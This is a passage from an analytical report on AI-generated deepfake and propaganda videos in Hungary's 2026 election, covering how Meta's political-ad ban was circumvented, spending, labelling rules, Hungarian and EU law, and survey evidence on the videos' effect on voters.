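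Advertising still reached far more people than the supporter groups did, which helps explain why pro-government advertisers kept trying to get past the ban.

### NEM's promoted films

NEM managed to advertise all of its AI videos on Meta's platforms, according to EDMO. Political Capital documented the same pattern across several films. NEM posted each film on its page and paid Facebook to show it more widely, and Meta recognised the advertisement as political only after a large audience had seen it or after it had ended.

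The delay comes partly from how Meta reviews advertisements. It checks each one at launch but does not always recognise political content then. A second check, while the advertisement is running, seems more thorough. Political Capital found that even then Meta often removed some versions of an advertisement and left similar or identical ones online for longer. AI-generated videos seemed to pass review more easily than other political content.

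Demény and colleagues collected the figures for NEM's most-watched films from Meta's Ad Library, a public database of advertisements. Each version in the table is a separate advertisement for the same film.

| Film | Published | Plays | Advertisement versions | Unique users reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoon | 10 October | 28 million | 6 | 600,000 to 1 million each |
| Straitjacket | 17 October | 7.4 million | 6 | 425,000 to 607,000 each |
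| Conscription | 31 October | 10 million | 30 | Not reported |
| Zelensky tracking app users | 6 November | 10 million | 12 | 400,000 to 640,000 each |
| Von der Leyen in the car | 28 November | 9.2 million | 6 | 414,000 to 897,000 each |
| Tisza Santa Claus | Late December | 17 million | 7 | "At least" 1.9 million in total |
| Telephone call | 4 February | 3.7 million | 15 | More than 400,000 each for some |

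The Christmas film is the clearest example of Meta identifying political advertising late. Its seven advertisements ran from 23 December to 1 January, and Meta classed them as political only after they had ended.

The cartoon may have been harder to recognise as political. Political Capital describes a NEM cartoon, probably the same one, in which a fox warns the animals living beside the river Tisza about a coming property tax. The film looks like a children's story, though a Hungarian adult would understand the reference at once.

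NEM and Orbán posted the telephone film on their pages on the same day, which allows a rough test of how much the advertising mattered. NEM's copy had about twice as many plays as Orbán's, and Demény and colleagues say NEM's advertisements played a decisive role in that. The comparison is imperfect because the pages had different followers, but a prime minister would normally reach more people than NEM without advertising.

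### Plays and unique users

A play is one start of a video, and a unique user is one account that the advertisement reached. Someone who watches a video three times adds three plays but only one unique user. Account numbers don't exactly match the number of people, since some people have several accounts and some have none.

The Christmas film was played 17 million times, or about twice for each of Hungary's 8.1 million eligible voters. The advertising figures suggest that its audience was much smaller than the electorate. Even if all 1.9 million accounts reached by the advertisements belonged to different eligible voters, they would make up only 23 percent of the electorate.

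The real share was probably lower. The Ad Library counts each advertisement's audience separately, so a person who saw three of the seven is counted three times. Demény and colleagues say they reached 1.9 million by totalling the library's data. If they simply added the seven figures, 1.9 million is the most accounts the advertisements could have reached. If all seven went to the same people, the audience could have been as small as about 270,000. The study's "at least" better fits the film's total audience, because other people saw it without an advertisement.

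The remaining plays must have come from repeat viewing and from people who found the film without the advertising. There were about nine plays for every account in the advertising total, and few people would choose to watch a campaign film nine times. Facebook also starts videos automatically as users scroll, so some plays will have lasted only a moment.

The cartoon's six advertisements together reached at least about a million accounts, since one of them reached that many by itself. They cannot have reached more than six million, and would have come close to that only if hardly anybody saw more than one. The 30 versions of the conscription film show how persistently NEM promoted it, but without reach figures it is unclear how many people saw it.

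### What NEM spent

In the first month of the ban, NEM spent at least 24 million forints (€62,000) on political advertisements, according to EDMO. By late March it had launched 183 of them on Meta's platforms and spent at least 73 million forints (about €200,000), according to Political Capital figures quoted in *Hungary’s Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2026), a monitoring brief by the Civil Liberties Union for Europe. Meta eventually classed 84 percent of the 183 as political but apparently never recognised the other 30 or so as such.

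This was much less than NEM had spent before. It spent roughly €400,000 a month on Facebook and YouTube between mid-June and October 2025, compared with known spending of about €35,000 a month under the ban. The actual fall was probably smaller, because the earlier figure includes YouTube and the later one is a minimum. The Ad Library publishes the cost only of advertisements identified as political, so the cost of those Meta failed to recognise is not public.

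The source of NEM's money is still unknown, but EDMO reports that one of its founders, Gábor Szűcs, was a candidate on Fidesz's party list.

### Four pages in one constituency

The anonymous pages worked on a much smaller scale. Not our war and a second page, Not our way (Nem a mi utunk), concentrated on justice minister Bence Tuzson's constituency, which covers Csomád, Csömör, Dunakeszi, Fót and Göd, near Budapest.

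Demény and colleagues counted 380 advertisements by Not our war and 93 by Not our way. Alliance4Europe, working with Political Capital, later put the totals at 379 and 112. The study by Demény and colleagues says that the pages targeted a single constituency, but this was not true of every advertisement. Lakmusz examined the 132 that Not our war had run by 20 February and found that 39 had targeted the whole country. The other 93 had gone only to Tuzson's five towns. (It is a coincidence that this number matches the first count for Not our way.)

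About 76,000 voters live in the constituency. Four of the two pages' films had between 182,000 and 210,000 plays each, more than two per local voter. One advertisement by Not our way reached 97,904 accounts, so it must have reached people who could not vote there. Facebook estimates where its users are, not where they are registered to vote, so an advertisement's audience can include teenagers, commuters and people from the next town. The advertisement clearly reached a large part of the constituency, but nobody can work out the exact share.

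Meta became much stricter with the page Not our war over time. It removed only one of the 70 advertisements the page launched in January, but 175 of the 233 from February and 65 of the 76 from March. Lakmusz found that Meta had taken down 18 advertisements by 20 February, all because they were too violent rather than because they broke the political advertising ban.

Meta also sometimes treated advertisements for the same film differently. On 6 February, the page launched ten advertisements for the film about a conscripted father. Meta removed five of them within four days for violence, but the other five ran until 23 February.

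The page "Not our way" appeared on 27 February. The next day it advertised a film about a soldier and his wife that Meta had just removed from "Not our war" for being political. The advertisement ran for almost four weeks and reached 76,831 accounts, roughly the number of voters in the constituency. Alliance4Europe found no sign that Meta connected the two pages, although they used identical videos and targeted the same towns.

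Two more pages advertised AI videos there while posing as supporters of small opposition parties. Dog Adventures (Kutyakalandok) promoted the candidate of the Two-Tailed Dog Party, and For a Clean Future! (Tiszta Jövőt!) promoted the Democratic Coalition's. Both pages attacked the Tisza candidate. The two parties denied any connection with the pages, and EDMO reports that they suspected Fidesz.

Alliance4Europe thinks the most likely aim was to split the opposition vote. The candidate with the most votes wins the constituency, so every vote that moved from Tisza to a small party would have helped Tuzson. This explanation is persuasive because the advertisements would have made little sense as an attempt to help a party that won less than 1 percent, but it does not identify who was behind them.

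The four pages ran 662 advertisements. Alliance4Europe could not establish who operated any of the pages, and does not claim that they had a common origin. Whoever paid for the advertisements spent money for weeks on the seat of one minister, Tuzson, who lost it.

### Advertisements by the candidates

Fidesz politicians also advertised under their own names. In January, 14 of the party's 106 constituency candidates ran political advertisements on Facebook, according to Lakmusz's *Despite Meta’s ban, Fidesz candidates successfully posted 162 political ads on Facebook* (2026). Meta classed 19 of their 181 advertisements as political and did not block the other 162.

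Political Capital then tracked 407 politicians and groups and found 457 political advertisements in the first six weeks of 2026. The Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory reports that 456 of them were linked to Fidesz's side. Lakmusz's *Russian disinformation campaigns against Hungarian opposition figures* names Fidesz, Tisza and the Democratic Coalition as their sources, which makes the problem sound evenly shared.

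The two accounts cannot both be exactly right, since one remaining advertisement could not have come from two opposition parties. Lakmusz may have meant that Political Capital monitored all three. If the Observatory's figure is correct, almost everyone who broke the ban in those weeks was on the government's side.

These counts cover political advertising in general, so they measure how well Meta enforced its ban but not how many AI videos got through.

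### The last week

On 30 March, less than two weeks before the vote, somebody created a Facebook profile named Károly Spingler, using a photograph of a Russian businessman. Within days it had launched at least 34 advertisements, some for AI videos about Tisza's energy policy and others for pro-government influencers. The advertisements cost more than 1.89 million forints (about €5,000). At least 6.8 million users saw them before Meta removed many of them, according to Liberties.

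The figure of 6.8 million is very likely the sum of the audiences of 34 advertisements, many of which appeared to the same people. Otherwise, a profile only days old would have reached the equivalent of 84 percent of the electorate. An average of 200,000 accounts per advertisement is still a lot for €5,000. The businessman's photograph is not evidence of Russian involvement, since anyone could have copied it.

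Two days before the election, Lakmusz's *A very busy week with political ads worth 2 million forints* described a network of at least 63 TikTok accounts and 17 Facebook pages. Together they had published at least 3,000 AI videos with the government's messages, an average of almost 40 each. NEM, by contrast, had paid to show a few films to very large audiences.

Lakmusz treated the pages as a network because they posted videos of similar length at a similar rate, and some used similar wording to warn that the content was AI-generated. It could not identify who was behind them. About half of the pages it initially found followed a TikTok channel linked to a celebrity close to the government and a journalist who had trained at Megafon. This suggests a connection with the pro-government media world but does not prove that the channel's owners run the network.

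TikTok deleted accounts, but new ones kept appearing, and the Facebook pages continued almost without interruption. Lakmusz gives no total number of plays, so the figure of 3,000 videos shows only how much was produced, and their audience may have been small. Demény and colleagues found that AI videos by other digital content creators usually had only moderate reach.

### Meta's response

Neither Liberties nor Alliance4Europe quotes an explanation from Meta for the late classifications. During the campaign, Political Capital reported 1,739 items to Meta, which removed 73 percent of them overall and 61 percent of the advertisements among them. Meta usually responded in less than a day, and within one or two hours on election day.

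Google enforced the ban less well than Meta did. Political Capital sent it 15 advertisements for the government's National Petition that were nearly identical to ones Meta had removed. Google didn't reply or take any of them down. It also deletes banned advertisements from its public database, so much less is known about advertising on YouTube than on Facebook.

Meta's main failure was dealing with each advertisement separately. Advertisers could place the same advertisement again after Meta removed it, and Liberties found no meaningful penalties for pages or accounts that kept breaking the ban. NEM was still advertising in February, after Meta had classed dozens of its earlier advertisements as political. Repeated violations by the same customer should not be hard to notice, even though new political films may be hard to recognise automatically.

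Fidesz's supporters, by contrast, accused Meta of restricting their posts to help the opposition. Euronews found that the allegation had no merit.

Researchers disagree about whether the ban did more good than harm. Liberties argues that it pushed attempts to influence voters online into less transparent forms without reducing them. UTS reports that journalists at Lakmusz see a net benefit because the ban severely disrupted a propaganda machine that had spent €5.4 million on advertising in the 2024 European election. Most political advertisements disappeared and NEM's known spending fell sharply, but the remaining advertisements were harder to trace. The Lakmusz journalists have the stronger case on the amount of advertising, since Fidesz's side had bought nearly nine-tenths of it while it was allowed.

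## Labels, law and complaints

Hungarian law did not require a label on AI-generated videos, so whether viewers learned that a video was AI-generated was mostly up to the person who posted it. The ban on political advertising limited who could pay to promote a video, but it did not change this.

### Which items had a label

Fidesz politicians disclosed the use of AI in some posts and left it out of others, and they did so in several different ways.

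| Item | Publisher | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Coffin film | Viktor Orbán | None |
| Magyar smashing the cardboard Orbán | Fidesz's parliamentary group | Spoken in the original programme, missing from the Facebook post |
| Magyar raging at a computer | Gergely Gulyás | Words in the video |
| Tisza activist sending people to Fidesz's booth | Balázs Orbán | Facebook tag, visible in the mobile app but not in a browser |
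| Lectern video | Balázs Orbán | None, according to Reuters |
| NEM's videos up to October 2025 | NEM | Mostly none |
| Eight-second clip of an angry Magyar | An influencer's Facebook page | None |
| Telephone video | Viktor Orbán | Caption above the video |
| Execution film | Fidesz and its Budapest branch | Accounts differ |

Warnings were often missing from the videos where viewers most needed them. Orbán put a caption on the obviously artificial telephone video, but the lectern video and the cardboard clip, which looked like ordinary footage, had none. Gulyás used the most durable method by putting the words inside the video, where they stay when somebody downloads and reposts it.

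The platforms had their own labelling rules. Demény and colleagues report that Meta decided in 2024 to label deepfakes instead of removing them, following a recommendation by the Oversight Board. Meta adds an "AI info" label if it detects standard technical markers in a file or the user declares the use of AI. Users can easily avoid the label by declaring nothing and uploading a file without markers. Research cited in the same study found that most AI-generated content had no label.

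TikTok and YouTube also require creators to label AI-generated content. YouTube removes videos that misrepresent a candidate or an event even if they are labeled. TikTok bans AI content that falsely shows what a public figure did, but its examples mostly concern interference with voting, such as false information that keeps people from the polls.

Meta set a high threshold for acting on the angry Magyar clip. According to the Oversight Board, a user report was sent for review, but an automated decision left the clip online, and no fact-checker had rated it. In *AI-Generated Video of Hungarian Politician* (2026), Meta explained that it removes misinformation likely to contribute to imminent physical harm or to interfere with political processes. It also thought the clip did not merit a label, because it was unlikely to create a "particularly high risk" of materially deceiving the public.

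EFCSN argued that a reasonable risk of misleading a significant part of the public should be enough for a label. This is a better test for an election campaign. Meta's other argument, that the clip appeared long before the vote, would also have counted against labelling the far more realistic lectern video, which Balázs Orbán posted a week earlier.

The Oversight Board took up the clip on 23 April 2026, after the election. That September it criticised Meta's rules for deepfakes and asked the company to prioritise AI content that users report, according to Bell (2026), *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*. It is unclear whether the Board was ruling on the Magyar clip. Meta has to respond to the recommendations within 60 days but does not have to follow them.

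### Whether a label protects viewers

Even when a label tells viewers that an event did not happen, the video may still influence them. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested this in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. Participants watched a deepfake in which someone seemed to confess to a crime or other wrongdoing. Some first read a warning that the video was fake, but most of them were still influenced by the confession when they judged the person's guilt.

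The lectern video is the closest Hungarian equivalent, since it also appeared to show a person admitting something damaging. A label would probably have helped some viewers but would not have undone the harm.

Warnings about deepfakes can also do harm. Demény and colleagues, citing research by Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2021), write that greater awareness of deepfakes does not necessarily help people recognise them and tends to make people more sceptical of all video. Politicians can exploit that scepticism by dismissing genuine recordings as fake, which researchers call the liar's dividend. This is a reason to label particular videos precisely instead of telling voters to distrust what they see in general.

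### Hungarian law in April 2026

Hungary had no comprehensive rule on AI in political communication when it voted. Demény and colleagues explain that the law treats AI as a tool and holds the person who makes or distributes the content responsible. A fake video can therefore amount to defamation, insult or misuse of personal data.

Private individuals, and organisations that are not media providers, had no duty to label AI content. Media providers had no explicit duty to label it either, but they had to inform the public truthfully. A viewer could still have argued that the public broadcaster breached the duty to inform truthfully by showing NEM's AI-generated reporter without identifying it as AI.

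The most relevant criminal provisions are section 226/A of the Criminal Code, which punishes making a false sound or picture recording capable of damaging someone's honour, and section 226/B, which covers publishing one. The distinction matters for the lectern video because Balázs Orbán published it, but nobody has established who made it.

Section 2:42 of the Civil Code separately protects human dignity and other personality rights. A person whose rights a video violates can sue whether or not its maker used AI, although using AI can make the maker's fault more serious. This protection is broader than the criminal offence because a drawing or written text can also violate a person's dignity.

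These remedies mostly come after the damage is done. A judgment months later would not have reached everyone who had seen the lectern video, and Index's correction of the invented tax programme came too late for voters.

### Magyar's complaint

On 29 October 2025, the day after the lectern video appeared, Magyar said he would file a criminal complaint accusing Balázs Orbán of defamation. Gábor Polyák, head of the School of Media and Communication at Eötvös Loránd University, told Reuters that Hungarian civil and criminal law protected people against defamatory fake videos, but that the courts had yet to test it (Komuves).

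Two days before the election, Demény and colleagues still reported only that Magyar had announced a complaint. It is unclear whether he filed it, and there is no known charge or judgment.

For Magyar's case to succeed at trial, the court would have had to find both that the recording was false and that the words damaged his honour. Wanting to tax some pensions is unpopular but hardly disgraceful, and many politicians have openly supported it. Magyar's best answer would have been that the video made him look like a liar, since he was promising voters the opposite.

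### What EU law added

Only part of the EU's AI Act applied on election day. Its bans on the most dangerous practices had applied since February 2025. One ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes significant harm. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of a company's annual turnover, whichever is higher.

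The Fidesz war films were manipulative in the everyday sense of the word, but a regulator would also have had to show that a film materially changed what people did and caused them significant harm. That is very hard to prove for one video in a campaign full of them.

The Act also classes AI systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour as high-risk. It permits them, but their providers must manage the risks, ensure human oversight and pass a conformity assessment. These duties did not yet apply in April 2026. They would more clearly cover a system built to persuade voters than a general video model used to make a campaign film.

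The most relevant rule for AI campaign videos is Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which requires anyone who uses AI in a professional capacity to make a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial. It took effect on 2 August 2026, sixteen weeks after the election. The Oversight Board noted that the European Parliament had expressed concern in November 2025 about unlabelled AI-generated political content in Hungary, particularly deepfakes.

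The EU delayed other parts of the Act that summer. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) reports that an amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, came into force on 27 July and moved the duties for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the amendment also gave providers of older AI systems more time to mark their output, but did not postpone the disclosure duty for deepfakes. The law firm Cobalt puts the extra time at four months, ending on 2 December 2026.

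According to Cobalt, content that was circulating before 2 August does not need a label, although the European Commission recommends adding one where technically feasible. Fidesz and NEM can therefore leave their campaign videos online without adding labels.

#### Deepfakes, satire and fiction

The Commission published guidelines on Article 50 on 20 July. The law firm Stephenson Harwood summarises their definition of a deepfake as AI-made or manipulated images, sound or video that resemble an existing person, object, place, entity or event and would falsely appear genuine. The lectern video clearly fits this definition.

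Works that are evidently artistic, satirical or fictional need only a disclosure that does not spoil the presentation. The word "evidently" excludes any ambiguous work from this lighter treatment, according to an analysis of the draft guidelines on the legal site Mondaq. Orbán's telephone video would probably have qualified, and his caption might have been enough disclosure. NEM could have met the rule for the straitjacket video with a modest notice.

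The execution film is harder to classify because it shows no real person. The final guidelines extended the definition to "plausibly existing subjects", according to a summary by the European Outdoor Group, a trade association. An invented Hungarian soldier who looks real might count as one. Fidesz could fairly argue that the film was evidently fictional because Hungary was not at war.

#### The duties of large platforms

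The Digital Services Act, rather than the AI Act, governs social media companies' responsibility for spreading deepfakes that other people made. It was already in force and requires platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to take effective measures against systemic risks, which Demény and colleagues say include harm from deepfakes. National authorities can also ask a platform to remove illegal content, such as a defamatory video.

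A related code of conduct on disinformation includes voluntary measures for platforms to warn users about harmful AI content and look for it proactively. The Act itself concerns a company's overall precautions, so one unlabelled video on Facebook would not prove a violation. Persistent failure to label realistic deepfakes during a campaign would be much stronger evidence.

No court or regulator is known to have applied these rules to the Hungarian material, so the table gives the most likely result for each kind.

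| Rule | Drawn street poster | Openly fictional film | Realistic deepfake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal Code, 226/A | Probably not, because a drawing is not a recording | Doubtful | Yes, if it can damage the person's honour |
| Civil Code, 2:42 | Possible if it violates dignity | Possible if it violates dignity | Possible, with a stronger case |
| AI Act's ban on manipulation | Very unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely without proof of significant harm |
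| AI Act, Article 50, from August 2026 | Probably not | Lighter disclosure if it resembles real people | Clear disclosure |
| Digital Services Act | Not on the street | Online, if part of a systemic risk | Online, if part of a systemic risk |

Article 50 also covers still images, so a photorealistic AI billboard could fall under it, unlike the comic's cover. The billboard of a grinning Zelensky would have been a borderline case.

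An earlier start date for the disclosure rule might not have changed much in Hungary. The government had chosen the National Accreditation Authority and the National Media and Infocommunications Authority to supervise the AI Act, so state bodies would have had to enforce the rule against the governing party during its campaign.

### Palkovics's proposal

In a speech in the summer of 2025, László Palkovics, the government's AI commissioner, called for a national code of ethics and a bill restricting the political use of AI before the election. According to Telex, he said the vote should not be about "who has more computer power and who can manufacture more fake stories". He added that both sides had the means to manipulate voters with AI, and that whether they did so was a matter of ethics.

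A week later, an administrator of the Warriors' Club posted the video of Ukrainian soldiers beating a man to death. Palkovics also defended his side's AI videos.

The restrictions he wanted did not become law in time. Two days before the election, Demény and colleagues still found no comprehensive regulation or labelling requirement, and urged politicians to draw up codes of conduct. It is unclear whether anybody drafted his bill. Fidesz had a two-thirds majority in parliament and could have passed one without opposition votes.

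A code of ethics would have been easier to introduce, since it would have needed only the parties' signatures. Krekó and colleagues point to Italy, where the fact-checking organisation Facta proposed a code on deepfakes in campaigns and the political parties signed it. A Hungarian version would have been unenforceable, but journalists and voters could have tried to hold Fidesz to its promise.

### Rules since the election

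The main known change since Magyar took office is the EU's disclosure duty for deepfakes, which now applies in Hungary. The June bill on street posters could require the removal of a giant AI-generated billboard because of its size, but it would not apply to a video on Facebook.

In opposition, Magyar had supported much tougher measures, calling in the spring of 2025 for disinformation to be criminalised. Two days later he posted a manipulated video of Orbán about Ukraine's EU membership, according to Hungarian Conservative's *Opposition Leader Magyar Caught Using Manipulated Video to Smear Orbán over Ukraine*. The outlet is hostile to Magyar, but if its account is right, a law like the one he wanted might have applied to him. That is also a reason to be wary of letting any government decide which political claims are criminal.

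### A Danish-style consent rule

Krekó and colleagues recommend a legal framework modelled on Denmark's. As they describe it, creators would have to clearly disclose AI-generated content and get explicit, informed consent from identifiable people before making or distributing AI depictions of them. Platforms would have to remove depictions made without that consent.

The main advantage of a consent rule is that Magyar would only have had to show that he was recognisable in the lectern video and had not agreed to it. He would not have had to prove that it damaged his honour or that Balázs Orbán meant to deceive anyone. A platform could check recognisability and consent in hours, while the video was still spreading. The rule would also address the weakness Clark and Lewandowsky found in labels, because it would require removing the deepfake instead of leaving it up with a warning.

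The same simplicity makes the rule dangerous for satire. Orbán would never have consented to the videos on Éájország, the YouTube channel that mocks his party, and could have used the rule to have them removed. The Danish government said in 2025 that its own proposal would permit parody and satire. Such an exception is necessary, but it would bring back the dispute that a consent rule is supposed to avoid, because NEM, for instance, could have called the straitjacket video satire.

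A rule covering every AI picture of an identifiable person, even a friendly one, also fits poorly with the distinction Krekó and colleagues draw between deepfakes and everyday campaign uses of AI. A narrower rule would require consent only for realistic content that viewers could mistake for a genuine recording. It would cover the lectern video and the cardboard clip, but not cartoons or obvious parody.

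Even the broad version would not cover some of the campaign's worst material, including the execution film and the shortened recording of Romulusz Ruszin-Szendi in the conscription film. There is nobody whose consent could be demanded for the execution film, and shortening the recording did not require AI.

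## What the imagery did to the campaign and to voters

Shortly before the election, Global Voices wrote that Orbán's messaging, paired with AI tools, "appears to be widening the divide in Hungarian society", but it gave no figures. Testing this would require asking supporters of both parties the same questions before and after the AI videos came out, then separating the videos' effect from that of television, billboards and the rest of the campaign. No known study has done this.

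### Whether AI widened the divide

The day after the vote, international observers said the ruling party's "divisive and fear-mongering rhetoric" had marred the campaign, according to the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Hungary's parliamentary elections* (2026). The observers were describing what Fidesz said, and voters may or may not have become more divided in response.

The best evidence on voters comes from a telephone survey of 1,000 adults that the pollster Medián carried out for Political Capital from 23 to 26 March 2026. Medián weighted the sample to match the census for gender, age, education and type of settlement. Political Capital's *Fidesz's political myths have lost their appeal* reports the answers on two of the accusations that the AI videos dramatised.

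| Claim | All respondents | Fidesz voters | Undecided voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, with help from the EU and NATO, is trying to draw Hungary into the war | 62% say false | 78% say true | 53% false, 23% true |
| Foreign governments and international organisations control the opposition | 58% say false | 56% say true, 22% false | 46% false, 25% true |

The two camps clearly disagreed about the war, but they differed less over the claim behind the servant videos, which only a little over half of Fidesz voters believed.

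A single survey cannot show whether the gap had grown. Péter Krekó, the director of Political Capital, told Teczár (2026) in the interview *Why were Russian disinformation, government propaganda and AI-generated campaigning ineffective* that more than half of voters in 2022 believed an opposition government would have sent men to the front. If the 2022 and 2026 questions measured roughly the same belief, it was no longer a majority view by 2026. The gap could still have widened if the remaining believers had become more certain. In March 2026, 67 percent of Fidesz voters called the war claim definitely true, but there is no matching figure from 2022.

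Some of the deepest distrust in the survey was Tisza voters' distrust of Fidesz, which AI videos about Magyar can hardly explain. Among Tisza voters, 76 percent thought Fidesz could commit election fraud, while 54 percent of Fidesz voters feared misconduct by the opposition.

Global Voices may still prove right in the long run. Botond Feledy, a foreign policy expert at the YouTube channel Partizán, argued in EDMO's campaign brief that there is much more evidence that disinformation divides societies over the years than that it swings votes on election day. He was talking about Russian disinformation, but the same could apply to a domestic campaign, though it would take years of surveys to find out.

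In the Medián survey, 90 percent of respondents called the political use of AI-generated or manipulated videos entirely unacceptable. About 30 percent of the electorate voted for Fidesz in April, so even if the remaining tenth of respondents all supported the party, roughly two-thirds of its voters would have rejected such videos. This is only an estimate, since the survey's mix of voters may have differed from April's, but it suggests that Fidesz used a method most of its own supporters disliked.

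### What the survey found about AI videos

Demény and colleagues reported the questions about AI. The percentages have different bases, which later accounts have sometimes mixed up.

| Finding | Share | Base | Approximate margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had seen political video on social media that they thought was AI-made or altered | 73% | All 1,000 respondents | ±3 points |
| The same, among Tisza supporters | 88% | Number not published | Unknown |
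| The same, among Fidesz supporters | 53% | Number not published | Unknown |
| Saw such videos at least "fairly often" | 71% | The 73% who had seen one | ±3 points |
| Had been unsure whether a video was real | 52% | The 73% who had seen one | ±4 points |
| Had believed a video that turned out to be AI-made or altered | 37% | All respondents, according to the fullest account | ±3 points |
| Found political use entirely unacceptable | 90% | All respondents | ±2 points |

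Political Capital's reports don't give margins of error, so the margins here assume a simple random sample. They are in line with the ±3.1 points that Medián stated for its telephone poll of 1,000 people a week earlier, according to Daily News Hungary's *Stunning poll lead for Tisza Party*. The margins for each party's supporters must be wider. If the sample included 300 Fidesz supporters, for example, their margin would be about 6 points, still far too small to explain a 35-point gap between the parties.

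The 52 percent who had been unsure are about 38 percent of all adults. It is less clear which group the 37 percent who had been fooled are a share of. Demény and colleagues refer to "respondents", but Political Capital's July 2026 study of Fidesz's defeat applies the figure to people who had encountered AI videos, which would make it about 27 percent of all adults.

The questions about being fooled and being unsure were separate, and the same person could answer yes to both. But the July study describes "another 52%" as uncertain, which implies that nine in ten viewers were either fooled or unsure. It also reports the 73 percent as a share of social media users, although Medián's sample represented all adults, including those who never use social media.

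As reported, the question about being fooled covered any fake video, political or not, whoever made it, so a fake clip of a singer might have counted. But people who still believed a fake, such as someone who watched Magyar "announce" a pension tax and never learned that he hadn't, would have had no reason to say yes. The 37 percent could therefore overstate or understate how many people the campaign's videos deceived.

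Medián's survey found that a large majority had noticed such videos and that many had felt unsure about them. Demény and colleagues write that the survey confirmed the videos' "massive" impact, but its reported questions didn't cover whether a video had changed anyone's opinion of Magyar or their vote.

### Noticing AI and seeing it

The question was about videos that people *thought* were AI-made, so the gap between the parties may not mean that Fidesz's videos reached its opponents much more than its supporters. A Fidesz voter who saw the lectern video and took it for a real speech would not have counted it. Demény and colleagues recognise this problem when they refer to "encountering – or at least perceiving" such content.

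A Tisza voter could also have made the opposite mistake, dismissing an embarrassing but genuine recording of Magyar as AI and answering yes.

Older and less educated people were also less likely to report seeing AI videos, perhaps because they spent less time on social media or because they recognised fewer of them as AI-generated. Tisza was stronger among the young, so age may explain part of the gap between the parties. The published results don't separate these explanations.

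Medián also asked people to rate their own ability to spot AI videos on a five-point scale. Tisza supporters averaged more than 4 and Fidesz supporters 3.2. People under 30 averaged 4.3, and those aged 65 or over averaged less than 3. This fits the idea that Fidesz voters overlooked more AI videos, but the ratings measure people's confidence rather than their skill.

Overall, 63 percent of respondents said they could recognise AI videos, while only 14 percent thought the average user could. Demény and colleagues conclude that people overestimate their own ability. They may be right, but the survey didn't test whether respondents could identify AI videos, so it could also be that people are good at spotting them and underestimate everyone else.

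The reported questions concerned video, not AI-generated pictures, which Demény and colleagues found played a dominant role on the Facebook pages of government-controlled media. In March, for instance, after the Hungarian authorities stopped a Ukrainian van carrying money and gold, the tabloid Ripost made an AI picture that exaggerated the amount of money and showed the arrested bank employees as gangsters, according to EDMO.

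### The election result

Tisza won 141 of the 199 seats, according to Reuters' *Magyar's parliamentary majority in Hungary increases after final count* (2026). Fidesz won 52 and the far-right party Our Homeland (Mi Hazánk) won 6. Reported vote shares differ because Hungarians vote for both a local candidate and a party list, and some reports leave out votes from abroad.

| Count | Tisza | Fidesz |
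|---|---|---|
| Votes for constituency candidates | 55.3% | 36.7% |
| All party-list votes | 53.2% | 38.6% |
| Domestic party-list votes only | 55.8% | 36.3% |

The figures for all party-list votes come from Diplomacy & Trade (2026), which also reports that Fidesz took 84 percent of the postal votes. Those votes explain most of the difference between the last two rows. By any of these counts, Fidesz had lost a great deal of support since 2022, when it won 54 percent of the list vote.

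Szelényi had cited calculations that Tisza would need 55 percent of the vote for a simple majority, but it won more than two-thirds of the seats with 53 percent of the list vote. It came first in 96 of the 106 constituencies, so the electoral system, which Fidesz had repeatedly amended, magnified Tisza's victory.

### Fear of war

Fidesz wanted voters to feel that war was close. Instead, the share of Hungarians who perceived an immediate threat of war fell from 46 percent in 2025 to 29 percent in 2026, according to polling by the Budapest institute Policy Solutions, reported by Political Capital.

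This fall in fear is the most direct evidence that the war films didn't frighten the country as a whole. It isn't conclusive, because fear might have fallen even further without the films, and it could have grown among Fidesz's core voters while the national average fell. But a party trying to make war the main issue would have expected fear to rise, or at least hold steady.

Ágnes Urbán, the director of the watchdog Mérték Media Monitor, told Teczár that fear cannot be intensified beyond a certain level. The outbreak of war shortly before the 2022 election helped Fidesz a great deal, but by 2024 it was already harder to persuade people that Europe wanted to fight. Krekó said that earlier Fidesz campaigns had offered a solution to something people were already worried about, such as utility prices, refugees or a new war next door, but that in 2026 the party had no new topic to exploit.

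Voters' reactions to a real incident in the last week of the campaign give this view some support. After an explosive device was found near the Serbian section of the TurkStream gas pipeline, Medián polled voters on 7 and 8 April. Among Fidesz voters, 59 percent considered it a serious threat, but 18 percent called it a politically motivated provocation. Most undecided voters thought it was staged. The 18 percent is a large share for a party that had spent months warning of Ukrainian attacks. The poll does not show whether AI videos had contributed to that suspicion.

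### Reach and engagement on social media

Judit Szakács of the CEU Democracy Institute reports an estimate that AI-generated videos smearing Magyar appeared 650 million times across YouTube and Facebook, which would be about 80 times for every registered voter. The figure counts how often the videos appeared on a screen and includes the period when political advertising was still allowed. Szakács attributes the videos to a new company run by a Fidesz ally, a description that matches NEM.

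Magyar's posts drew more responses than Orbán's. Political Capital ranked Facebook posts from 13 January to 13 March and found that Magyar's 50 most popular had 4.8 million reactions, comments and shares, compared with 2.8 million for Orbán's. In the week from 2 to 9 April, Magyar had about 50 percent more interactions from 61 posts than Orbán had from 81, or roughly twice as many per post. Pro-Fidesz politicians published about two and a half times as much as Tisza politicians that week but received around 3.5 million fewer reactions.

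Krekó told Teczár that Magyar's most popular posts had "at least twice as many interactions" as Orbán's. The totals for the top 50 posts give a ratio of about 1.7, so he either rounded up or used other data.

Political Capital attributes the difference to style. Magyar held livestreams, posted longer videos and replied to comments, while Orbán increasingly relied on short, staged clips that repeated the campaign's slogans. This is plausible, but supporters of a party that expects to win may simply be more enthusiastic online.

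The figures also provide little evidence about AI in particular. Demény and colleagues note that Orbán rarely posted AI content, so the comparison with Magyar is mostly between two politicians' ordinary posts. A reaction does not necessarily show approval either, since an angry face counts as much as a heart.

### Magyar's warnings and mockery

Krekó and his colleagues give Magyar much of the credit for weakening the attacks on him. He used pre-bunking, which means warning people of an expected false claim or smear before it appears. The research goes back to 1961, when McGuire compared the approach to vaccination. A person who has already met a weak version of an argument, and knows why it is misleading, should find it easier to resist the full version later.

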